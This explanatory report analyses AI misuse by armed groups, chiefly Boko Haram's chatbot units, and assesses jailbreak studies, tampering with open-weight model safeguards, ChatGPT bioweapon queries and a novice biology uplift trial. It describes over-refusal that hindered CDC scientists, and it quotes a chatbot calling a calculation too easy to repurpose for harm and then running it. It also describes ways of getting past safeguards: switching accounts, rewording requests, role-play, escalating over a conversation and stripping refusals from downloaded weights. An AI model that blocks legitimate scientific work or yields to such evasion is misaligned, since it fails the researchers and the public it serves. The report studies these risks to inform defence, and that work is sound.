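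Groups can also make better use of the answers. The specialists who tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI thought beginners would lack the practical skill to follow its advice on biological weapons. Boko Haram had experienced fighters and mechanics who could try out advice on conventional weapons, and a unit that could go back to the chatbot when the advice failed. A wrong answer protects the public less if the person who receives it can recognise the mistake or ask again.

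If a unit asks a whole faction's questions from one account, that account should look far more suspicious to a company's reviewers than 50 accounts that each ask one question. But if the unit spreads its questions over six companies' products, each company sees only part of the record. The unit's members also pass on other people's questions, so they have no need to reveal the anger or despair that CCDH's supposed teenagers showed. A chatbot that tries to talk them out of violence is unlikely to dissuade them.

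Juelich wants developers to test their systems "against trained groups that share methods, switch accounts and keep coming back". OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT agent fell short of this, since the UK AI Security Institute's testers faced no account bans and the company's own enforcement test covered only two days of traffic. A more realistic test would run for several months with bans enforced, and would give a team a supply of new accounts and let its members share what they learn. It would measure how much useful help the team got before the company shut it out, which an attack success rate for single prompts cannot measure.

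### How far the interviews can be trusted

Premium Times found no platform records, forensic evidence or technical data in the report connecting Boko Haram with the products the interviewees named. Juelich acknowledges that she could not independently corroborate several claims. Without chat logs, nobody outside the group can check what the units asked, which model they used or whether the answers were correct.

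Former fighters may misremember, or exaggerate to make their story more interesting. Many of the group's members also had no direct contact with the chatbots, so a fighter who received advice from an AI unit might credit the chatbot with something a member of the unit already knew.

One former member said, "There is nothing we haven't received an answer on", and added that the group believed AI "knows everything". Other interviewees described refusals. These accounts could both be true if the units eventually got an answer by rewording the request or switching products. However, people who believe that a chatbot knows everything are poor judges of whether its answers are correct.

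The outline of the story is still credible. Former members of both factions described training and specialist units, even though the factions are rivals and got their training through different contacts. To invent the story, they would have had to agree on many administrative details about subscriptions and access. The interviews are therefore fairly good evidence that the factions organised their use of chatbots, but much weaker evidence that this made them more effective.

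The foreign trainers make the chatbots' effect especially hard to judge. Juelich thinks armed groups are passing on AI skills through the same routes they have long used to share knowledge of weapons, drones and tactics. If a faction's bombs improved after the trainers came, the cause could have been the chatbots, the trainers' own knowledge or more practice. One former fighter said the group had learned from AI how to deploy its men better after losing 60 of them in one attack, but it might have learned this from the loss itself.

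Juelich doesn't claim that she measured how much AI improved the group's capabilities or that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. She also didn't find that the group had used AI to build a weapon of mass destruction. HSToday reports that some former members were open to mass-casualty weapons but that the group's use of AI remained conventional. Openness in an interview is a reason for concern, but an attack with such weapons would also require a plan, materials and people who know how to handle them.

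### What the companies say

OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that its policies prohibit terrorist activity and that it can disable accounts, block related ones and work with law enforcement (*How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic said it designs its safeguards to refuse dangerous requests, including those about attack planning and explosives, and that "no single company can counter these threats alone". Google also says its models are designed to refuse such requests, according to Pulse Nigeria's *Boko Haram now prompts AI?*. According to Sada El-Balad's *الذكاء الاصطناعي خارج السيطرة*, an Arabic summary of the New York Times' coverage, Meta said that the study mainly covered older versions of its models and that it had since strengthened their safeguards, while xAI and DeepSeek did not comment.

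The age of the models is a fair objection, since Juelich did not test whether the same methods still work. ASIS International doubts that safeguards have improved much, citing a Future of Life Institute study that found companies' safety commitments had mostly eroded since 2025. That finding does not settle whether safeguards have improved, because a company's model can get better at refusing even as its commitments weaken.

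Tests of newer models are more relevant, and some companies' models did much better in them than others. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for explosives on Grok and Gemini but none on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. However, a group that compares products needs only one of them to answer, and Boko Haram's units could adapt their attacks, whereas FAR.AI's were static. In November, IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reported that four leading chatbots had supplied information for hypothetical attacks after initially refusing.

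It is unclear from these statements whether the companies searched their records for Boko Haram's accounts or found any. Such a search is the most direct way to check what the interviewees said, though it might fail because the units used software to hide their location and outsiders helped to manage their accounts. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, proposes a centre where security-cleared officials and company representatives would share this kind of information. She told the Washington Examiner that Juelich's interviews are imperfect on their own but could become very valuable alongside company data and classified intelligence.

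### Deaths linked to AI and deaths caused by it

In its tracker of plots and attacks, Tech Against Terrorism has linked more than 30 cases and 70 deaths to AI. The problem so extends well beyond Nigeria, but these links do not mean that AI caused the deaths.

AI caused a death if the victim would have lived had the attacker not used it. Suppose an attacker asks a chatbot about an attack and then kills ten people. If the chatbot's answer was also in the first result of a web search, the attack would almost certainly have happened anyway, so AI almost certainly caused none of the deaths. If the attacker would have killed six people without the chatbot's advice, AI caused four deaths. If the plan would have failed without it, AI caused all ten. A count of deaths linked to AI would rise by ten in all three cases.

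AI caused about seven of the 70 deaths if 90% would have happened anyway, and 35 if half would have. Readers cannot tell from the tracker which case applies, and investigators seldom can either, because they would need to know what the attacker would have done without a chatbot.

The count could also be too low, because it includes only public cases and many attackers may have used chatbots without anyone finding out. In Boko Haram's case, the number of linked deaths could rise sharply if investigators identified every attack on which one of the AI units gave advice and counted everyone who died in it. The higher number still would not show how many of those deaths AI caused.

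A chatbot can also affect an attack without making the attacker more skilled. *AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, considers how future AI could increase the risk from bombers by improving their technical skill or making them harder to detect. Plotters might be harder to detect if they did not have to ask other people for help, since those contacts can give a plot away. This matters less for Boko Haram, whose use of chatbots led to more contact with outsiders.

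### Efficiency or new abilities

Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, says Juelich's interviews support what his own research had begun to find. He calls AI a "force multiplier" and, like CSIS, thinks it is more likely to improve what terrorist groups already do than to give them new types of attack. Boko Haram had fought for more than a decade and killed large numbers of people before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

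The strongest evidence against this view would be an attack that a group could not have carried out without AI, and Juelich doesn't claim to have found one. ASIS International quotes her report as saying that several improvements together enabled complex operations that no single improvement could have. This doesn't show that the group needed AI, because it might have made the same improvements by other means, such as hiring an expert or practising for longer.

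The sceptics are probably right about what Boko Haram had done with AI by 2025, but greater efficiency can still lead to many deaths. If a group carries out 100 attacks a year that kill five people each, killing 10% more people per attack means 50 more deaths a year. That could be more than a single attack with a new kind of weapon would kill, but the increase would be much harder to notice in the statistics.

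A chatbot that teaches a fighter to use an unfamiliar weapon gives him a new ability, even if others in his group already had it, while one that gives a bomb-maker a quicker answer only makes him more efficient. Pulse Nigeria reports that security experts worry chatbots could give lower-ranking members technical knowledge that once only a few specialists had. Boko Haram's own rules limited this effect by keeping most fighters away from the chatbots.

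Past technologies offer some reason for caution about AI's longer-term effects. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes how, from the 1990s onwards, digital technologies let terrorist networks replace closely knit organisations and reach the whole world. Email and websites changed how terrorists organised, even though they were not weapons. AI could do the same without helping anyone build a new kind of bomb.

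The interviews alone can't establish how many people, if any, Boko Haram has killed because of AI. Researchers could make some progress by comparing the results of cells that had access to an AI unit with those of similar cells that did not. They would also have to separate the effect of the chatbots from that of the foreign trainers, ideally by finding cells that received ordinary weapons training but no help with AI.

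## Open-weight models whose safeguards can be removed

When a company blocked one of Boko Haram's accounts, the group's AI unit had to open another. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers does not need an account that a company could block, because it has its own copy of the weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds.

### What remains after publication

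Most safeguards around a hosted model run on the host's computers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that users can switch off any filters a developer publishes with the weights. When people run the model themselves, the developer cannot see what they ask, so it cannot ban anyone or make a referral. The only safeguards left are those trained into the model, and users can train or edit those out too.

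The developer also cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the earlier version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that Casper and colleagues say has more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI could publish a safer version, but people could keep using the old one.

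*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found little public evidence that the leading open-weight developers tested their models especially hard before release, although so much depends on the model itself. The paper also introduces software for such tests.

### Kimi K3 and cyber attacks

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published the model's weights on 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published the results of a joint test in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested only cyber attacks, so their results provide no evidence about weapons.

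One test measured how well models could build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model for cyber attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The strongest models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

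In the other test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The most capable US models got to step 28.5 on average. The network had no defenders and the test did not penalize models for setting off alarms, so a real company should be harder to attack.

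Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the US models' outer safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but the public gets versions with those safeguards on. The gap between 17 and 28.5 steps therefore reflects ability, and the gap in what an ordinary user can obtain is probably smaller.

When a model is about to become open-weight, its ability matters more than its safeguards, because users can remove the safeguards. They can also keep trying, so even a low success rate matters. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anything from below 1% to about 45%.

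### What Mindgard found

The evidence about Kimi and weapons comes from Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing. In July, its researchers jailbroke two hosted or downloadable Kimi models, K2.6 and K3 Swarm, and got advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told the BBC that a jailbroken Kimi would also volunteer advice on other harmful subjects and become "inventive and creative", according to bdnews24's *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026).

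Mindgard also believed that hackers could use a compromised K2.6 to run code on the computers that host it and reach the internet from there. The host can fix that weakness in its service, but it can't remove the model's tendency to discuss weapons from copies that people have downloaded.

Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* reports that the researchers did not establish whether the advice would work. Mindgard therefore showed that the safeguards could fail, but it did not show uplift. The bdnews24 report does not give a success rate, so we cannot compare Kimi with the models that FAR.AI tested.

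Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights, and again a week later. Mindgard says Moonshot made contact only after the BBC asked for comment in September. Moonshot told the BBC that it welcomed outside scrutiny, was holding an internal review and was talking to Mindgard. It also told Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in its own tests. Both accounts can be true, since a model may refuse nearly every plain request and still comply when jailbroken. But a refusal rate is a poor defence of an open-weight model because it covers only unaltered copies.

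### Two stripped models

In Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, the two models stripped of their safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of requests, which shows how little of a model's safeguards may survive in an altered copy. The benchmark's designers nevertheless concluded that a model's safety did not depend on whether it was open or closed. Falcon3, an open model, ranked beside Claude, a closed one, at the top of the benchmark. This supports their conclusion, but only for the version of Falcon3 that its developer published. A stripped copy of Falcon3 would not keep that ranking, and Claude's users cannot make a stripped copy because they don't have access to its weights.

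The danger of a model stripped of its refusals depends on how capable the original was and how much of that ability survives, not just on how often the stripped model complies. Removing refusals adds no knowledge, so a small model that knew little chemistry will answer every question poorly instead of refusing some. The process can also damage the model's abilities.

### Training that resists tampering

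Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, with little success so far. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. It scored the altered models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. To exclude models that tampering had broken, it counted only alterations that left a model with at least 90% of its original score on a general knowledge test.

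Under the most effective tampering, all 21 models scored above 0.74. Some had received no safety training to begin with, so the stronger evidence comes from five versions of one Meta Llama model that other researchers had specially hardened, all of which also failed. For each kind of tampering, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 combinations of settings on each model and reported the worst outcome. The worst outcome is relevant because someone with a private copy can also keep trying, and no account reviewer will notice the failed attempts.

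The main tests covered models with up to eight billion weights. Kimi K3 is far larger, and larger models may be harder to alter without damage. Still, a developer that relies on refusal training should assume that someone will remove it. Casper and colleagues think that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make removing them too burdensome for most people.

### Leaving the knowledge out

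A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. If a model never learnt how to do something, removing its refusals will not produce good instructions. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on filtered text.

The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words. More than 90% of documents were not flagged and went straight into the training data. The stricter version discarded all flagged documents. In the milder version, during the last stage of training, a classifier checked the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

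The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions about biology that could matter for weapons, and about as well on everything else. The researchers then retrained them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred retraining steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps. Retraining on harmless text, which quickly undid another defence, had no effect on the filtered models.

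This is the most promising result for open-weight models, but it has limits. The questions were multiple-choice and tested related knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon. The original test was also poor, because choosing the longest of the four answers was right 46% of the time, compared with an expected 25% for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore had to remove the questions that a model could answer without knowing any biology.

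Filtered models can still use dangerous information that someone gives them, and they did well when O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer. Additional training that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material reduced this ability, and worked best together with filtering. But no defence in the study withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied passages. The researchers reply that someone who can find the right passage gets little extra from the model. That is fair when the passage states a simple fact, but less so when a beginner needs the model to explain a technical paper and connect it with five others.

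Results elsewhere are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which filtering had little effect on gpt-oss. They conclude that filtering works best when a developer removes a whole scientific field, and works badly for narrow topics and for general tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. It would not help with many of the questions in CCDH's test, because no developer could remove everything about buildings and ordinary firearms from a model's training data.

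Removing a whole field of knowledge from a model also makes it less useful to people who work in that field. Developers could instead confine the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training, then cut that part out before publication. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) explains that this gives the developer two models, a complete one for vetted users and a reduced one for everyone else. That paper is about models that learn from biological sequences instead of text. The developers of two such models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left large sets of viral data out of training, but nobody had yet tested how well this protection resists tampering or whether it weakens as models grow.

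### Who answers for an altered model

Suppose a company publishes a model, a stranger removes its safeguards and uploads the result to a repository, another company hosts that copy, and a customer uses it to plan an attack. Casper and colleagues warn that such chains, which often cross borders, make it hard to tell who is accountable. Leaving aside legal requirements, it seems reasonable to ask what each party knew and could have prevented.

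The user is most to blame because only the user intended the attack. Garraghan and Alan Woodward, a professor at the University of Surrey, both want more effort put into finding and prosecuting people who misuse AI. But prosecution is a weaker protection with an open-weight model than with a hosted one. A private copy leaves no record with a company that could alert the police beforehand, and a trial after a mass-casualty attack comes too late for the victims.

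Removing a model's safeguards is not always wrong. Hossain and colleagues did it to 21 models to measure the danger. But someone who publishes a very capable model without its safeguards knowingly removes them for every later user. The publisher may never learn who those users are, which makes them less culpable than an attacker who uses the model, but still culpable.

Developers of open-weight models should expect others to remove the safeguards, since every model in the *TamperBench* study failed. A developer therefore has a weak defence if it says only that it published a model with safeguards and a stranger deliberately removed them. Before publishing, a developer should remove the safeguards in its own laboratory, test what the model can then do, and base the decision to publish on the result. It has done what we can reasonably ask if the test shows that the model offers little help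 beyond what a textbook provides. A developer that chose not to run the test is partly responsible for the risk.

Repositories have less control than developers, since deleting a file does not delete the copies people have already made. Casper and colleagues put the number of text models retrained specifically to disable safeguards in the thousands. A repository can't study each one in depth, but it can prioritize altered copies of the most capable models and make those harder to find.

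A company that hosts the stripped model is much better placed to prevent misuse, because hosting restores controls that were lost when the weights were published. The host can filter requests, keep records and ban customers. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that any company with servers can offer an open-weight model, and that competition between hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Lower prices benefit customers, but the competition also gives hosts a reason to spend less on monitoring. Requiring the same monitoring from every host would remove the cost advantage of careless ones, at least within one country.

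Tech Against Terrorism also favours action where models are distributed and evaluated over a ban on open models. This could work fairly well for large models that need specialised hardware, since most users will depend on a host. But some open-weight models are small enough to run on a personal device (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*), which leaves no host to regulate. For those models, nearly all the responsibility for preventing misuse falls on the developer before publication.

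### Whether to publish

Open release has large benefits, some of them for safety. Outside researchers can't retrain or take apart a closed model, so most tampering experiments depend on published weights. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patients' records to another company. Customers can adapt the model and avoid depending on a few suppliers. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that this independence also protects people from governments that might interfere with access to information.

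Warnings about open models often come from companies that compete with them. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of Open Markets Institute Europe, an anti-monopoly group, says that many people hold these safety concerns sincerely, but that OpenAI and Anthropic also face cheaper rivals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denies wanting to ban open models and, in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), calls them a "public good" if they lack dangerous capabilities. Many supporters of open release could agree with that but dispute which models it covers and who should decide.

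The case for delaying a release because it can't be undone is strongest for models near that line. If a developer waits three months and the model proves harmless, the public has lost three months of use, whereas a developer that immediately publishes a model that proves dangerous can't correct the mistake. Waiting achieves much less when an equally capable model is already in circulation, so the case for delay applies mainly to the most capable open-weight models.

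Tests of today's closed models give developers a rough idea of what open-weight models will soon be able to do. Hedlin cites a UK AISI estimate from July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights only eleven days after offering the model as a service and four days after the British and American institutes released their assessment. A longer period of hosted access would have let outsiders test the model's weapons capabilities too, while Moonshot could still change or withhold it. The Manhattan Institute proposes that US companies publish capable models on a regular schedule, each after an independent evaluation of its risks, in return for some protection from antitrust law.

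Chinese developers have since become more cautious about cyber attacks, after their government proposed to ban exports of the most dangerous tools. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Moonshot reduced the offensive abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a later model, and that Alibaba released its newest flagship model without publishing the weights. Alibaba can still monitor or withdraw that model, but outside researchers can't examine the full version, and customers can't run it on their own machines.

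## Biological weapons questions in ordinary use of ChatGPT

A developer that hosts its own model can see what people ask. In July 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, and that some had received detailed answers. They appear to have been ordinary users, not paid testers.

### What the Journal reported

According to Digital Trends, the questions started after OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed some of the conversations. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) quotes the Journal's finding that the experts judged some answers "deadly accurate". ChatGPT had explained the steps at a level a high school student could follow. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon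 recipes*, OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities, and no US law required it to.

The Journal learned of the experts' verdict from people familiar with the matter, so we don't know how many answers the experts read or what share they thought accurate.

The number of users is also hard to interpret. A few hundred is roughly one in a million of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, but OpenAI can count only the people it noticed. In Karne's experiment, monitors were worst at catching the requests that the model answered, so the conversations OpenAI missed may include a higher share of successful ones. Some of the people it caught may also have been harmless. According to Realitatea's *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*, a Romanian summary, the Journal found it unclear whether such users wanted weapons or were testing the chatbot's limits. In a more alarming case,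 a user reportedly got detailed instructions for a toxin and then mentioned wanting to kill their parents.

OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons. That makes the findings less alarming in one respect, since a poisoner usually threatens a few people and an infectious disease could reach millions. But poisons generally take less skill to make than viruses, so a correct answer about poison is more likely to help the person who asked.

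The company also said it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release, and alerts the police when it judges a danger to be credible. Its spokesperson told the Journal that the safeguards had become "significantly stronger", according to Herald Business. That is plausible, because outside testers helped OpenAI fix many weaknesses in 2025. Still, the bans came too late to stop some users from getting detailed answers.

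By 2024, OpenAI's own tests had reportedly shown that extended questioning could draw increasingly dangerous biological guidance out of ChatGPT. The company treated GPT-5 as High risk in biology at launch in August 2025. The Decoder reports that OpenAI lowered the model's rating that autumn, even though employees kept finding problematic answers. The newer GPT-5.6 models carry the High rating, so OpenAI can't have permanently concluded that such models pose less risk.

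### Why long conversations weaken refusals

Herald Business reports that OpenAI discovered ChatGPT could "forget" its rules in long conversations. The model's training stays in its weights and only the text it responds to changes, so it doesn't literally forget.

A model is less likely to refuse a dangerous question that goes only slightly beyond its last answer than the same question asked at the start of a conversation. At the start, the question looks much like the examples the model learned to refuse. After twenty harmless exchanges, it is a small part of a long and mostly innocent text, and safety training probably included fewer examples like that. The model's own earlier answers also make further help more likely, as fabricated answers do in some jailbreaks.

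Refusals also help the user, who can see roughly which part of a request caused the problem and change it. A user who learns nothing from a refusal can still try again in the next turn.

Cisco, which also sells AI security products, has published the most detailed figures on this. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) gives the full results of the 15-model comparison that Help Net Security summarised. The researchers sent each model 2,006 single prompts. They also made 6,986 adaptive attacks across 1,456 conversations. The requests ranged from profanity to murder. An attempt counted as a success only if the attacker achieved the objective, with no partial scores.

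| Model | Single prompts that succeeded | Attacks in conversation that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

An earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models found success rates two to ten times higher in conversation, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In the new study, the rate fell for all three Amazon models, so conversation doesn't weaken every model. The two columns also appear to cover different mixes of requests, so conversation alone doesn't explain the gap between them.

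Conley and Chang also compare five conversational attack strategies. Across all the models, role-play worked most often, in 30% of attacks, and gradual escalation, the usual explanation for these failures, worked least often, in 20%.

These rates are per attack, and a conversation contained 4.8 attacks on average. For someone who needs only one answer, the rate per conversation matters more. If the attacks were independent, Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 11.2% per attack would mean at least one success in about 43% of conversations. If successes tended to cluster in the same conversations, the figure could be as low as about 11%.

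The evidence here gives no success rate for biology. The Journal reported that Cisco's researchers bypassed the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns and drew out potentially dangerous biological answers. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) adds in its headline that success rates "hit 88%", but that is Grok's rate across all subjects. Rates ranged from 3.7% for bomb threats to 61.3% for murder, so an overall rate is a poor guide to any one subject.

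It is an especially poor guide to biology. Cisco tested the models without the filters that companies add to their products. In FAR.AI's test, those filters protected biology much better than other fields on the two weakest models. The five-turn result shows that the safeguards can fail on biology, but not how often they do.

Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, told the Journal that no model can be completely safe from a persistent user. Cisco has an interest in that conclusion because it sells extra protection. But UK AISI, which has no such commercial interest, also kept finding universal attacks on ChatGPT agent after OpenAI had strengthened it.

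### What specialists got from the same products

The New York Times had reached similar conclusions in an April 2026 investigation, which The Star republished as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). Scientists showed Times reporters more than a dozen conversations with chatbots about biological attacks.

David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, tested an unreleased model for an AI company. The model gave him a plan for an attack with a modified pathogen, and he was most disturbed that it answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. The company then added safeguards that he considered insufficient. A confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the company.

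Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, shared conversations he had with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. He sometimes posed as a crime writer or an ethicist, but often presented himself as a scientist. In one conversation, ChatGPT declined to run a calculation because it would be "too easy to repurpose for harm", but then ran it. Another scientist asked Google's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, for instructions on making a dangerous virus. He received an 8,000-word response that he thought could significantly help an attacker despite some errors.

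All three companies said the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google added that its newest models no longer answered the more serious requests. However, The Star mentions a new study in which Google's latest model was worse than other leading models at refusing dangerous biology questions. Alexandra Sanderford, who works on safety at Anthropic, said there was "an enormous difference" between plausible text and what someone would need to act.

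Sanderford is right about the difference, but the companies' standard is too lenient. Hardly any single answer contains everything an attacker needs. An answer that is useless to a beginner can still help a great deal if it supplies the missing part to someone who already has most of the knowledge.

The Times asked seven outside experts about the conversations, and their comments suggest that the more serious risk is chatbots helping experienced people rather than amateurs. Jens Kuhn, a specialist in biological weapons, said that experienced people often struggle less with making a virus than with turning it into a weapon, and that some of the chatbots' advice could help them plan. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, also worried more about experienced people. He doubted that an amateur could build a virus at all, and compared the task to taking apart a Swiss watch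 and putting it back together.

It is also reasonable to stay calm, because there have been only a few dozen biological attacks since 1970, all fairly small, and most experts the Times consulted think a catastrophe is unlikely. They still worry because a single successful attack could kill millions.

Relman and Esvelt know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. Most people who asked ChatGPT about poisons presumably lacked that expertise, so the scientists' conversations are weak evidence of what those people could have done with the answers they got.

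### A laboratory trial with beginners

Researchers have to test beginners in a laboratory to find out what they can do with a chatbot's help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone.

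Participants worked without guidance for eight weeks, in up to 39 sessions of four hours each. Their five tasks together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. The researchers described only the goals, and participants had to work out the methods and choose the right materials from a long list. The judges did not know which participants had used a model.

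The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). A difference of one person is no evidence that models made people worse at the tasks. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from models reducing the success rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it.

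The trial was too small for a task this hard. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8% of people would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Its failure to find a significant difference is therefore weak evidence against a moderate effect.

The other results suggest a small benefit. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, a larger share of the group with models had completed all but one of them.

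After seeing how few people finished, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of beginners would succeed at a task without AI, about 28% would succeed with it, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%. An analysis chosen after seeing the results deserves less trust than a planned one, but the other statistical models the researchers tried gave broadly similar estimates.

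The models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials, errors that were hard for beginners to notice. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because much laboratory work is easier to learn by watching. People with access to the models lost confidence in them over the weeks, while those without access became more convinced that AI would have helped.

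### Why the trial says little about later models

Participants mostly used models that were already available in June 2025. GPT-5, which OpenAI had rated as High risk, became available about two weeks before the trial ended, so the trial provides almost no evidence about it. Newer models may make fewer of the errors that held participants back, and Hong and colleagues mention a specialised biology tool that already does. People are also getting better at using AI, and software that controls laboratory equipment could replace some of the manual skill the beginners lacked.

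Newer models' better test scores don't settle how much they help beginners either. GPT-6 Astra later got the highest score SecureBio had seen on its virology test, but The Star cites a study in which an earlier ChatGPT model had already outperformed 94% of expert virologists on difficult laboratory questions. The trial suggests that such scores can overstate how much a model helps a beginner. The effect of newer models could be much larger than 1.42 or about the same, and only another trial could show which. Even then, the results would lag behind the technology, since this trial ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026.

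The design also limits what we can infer about attacks from the trial. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain the materials themselves, a stage at which an attacker might fail or attract attention. Their models had no safety classifiers, so the trial measured what people could learn from the models without that safeguard, not what the public could get from them. It tested only beginners, so it provides no evidence about the experienced people who worry Kuhn and Palacios. The researchers warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

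### The cost of refusing scientists

This uncertainty isn't enough reason to refuse every sensitive question about biology, because refusals can also do harm. The Journal also reported that Claude's restrictions had hindered researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak. According to Digital Trends, they were trying to work with information about a pathogen. The account leaves out how long the restrictions delayed them and whether anyone suffered as a result. Scientists responding to an outbreak need to know how a disease spreads and what makes it deadly, and an attacker might ask the same things.

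OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have weighed this drawback differently. OpenAI's executives reportedly told employees that models shouldn't refuse too often, because health researchers and drug developers rely on them. Anthropic chose strict limits on biology and, in Sanderford's words, accepts "some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution". Predictably, ChatGPT answered people it should have refused, while Claude hindered the CDC.

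A developer can soften a refusal by passing the question to a weaker model. Claude Fable 5 does this for sensitive biology questions and tells the user so (Fortune, 2026). A scientist gets a worse answer instead of none, but this is safe only if the weaker model can't or won't give a harmful answer. When the Times asked Claude about a microbe that threatens crops, Claude refused and suggested an older version, which went into detail. Sanderford said Anthropic did this deliberately because older models were less likely to provide harmful information, which may be true on average but was not true in this case.

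Verified access, as in OpenAI's trusted-access programmes, deals with the problem more directly. A scientist applies to the developer, proves who they are and where they work, and explains what they need. If the developer approves, it relaxes some biology restrictions on that account and keeps them for everyone else. Esvelt wants companies to withhold more biological information from the public and share it only with approved users. Anthropic already limits access to a whole model, Claude Mythos 5, mostly to vetted organisations, according to DW.

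Such a scheme has to be in place before an emergency, because a health agency can't wait for approval during an outbreak. It would also disadvantage scientists who have no institution to vouch for them.

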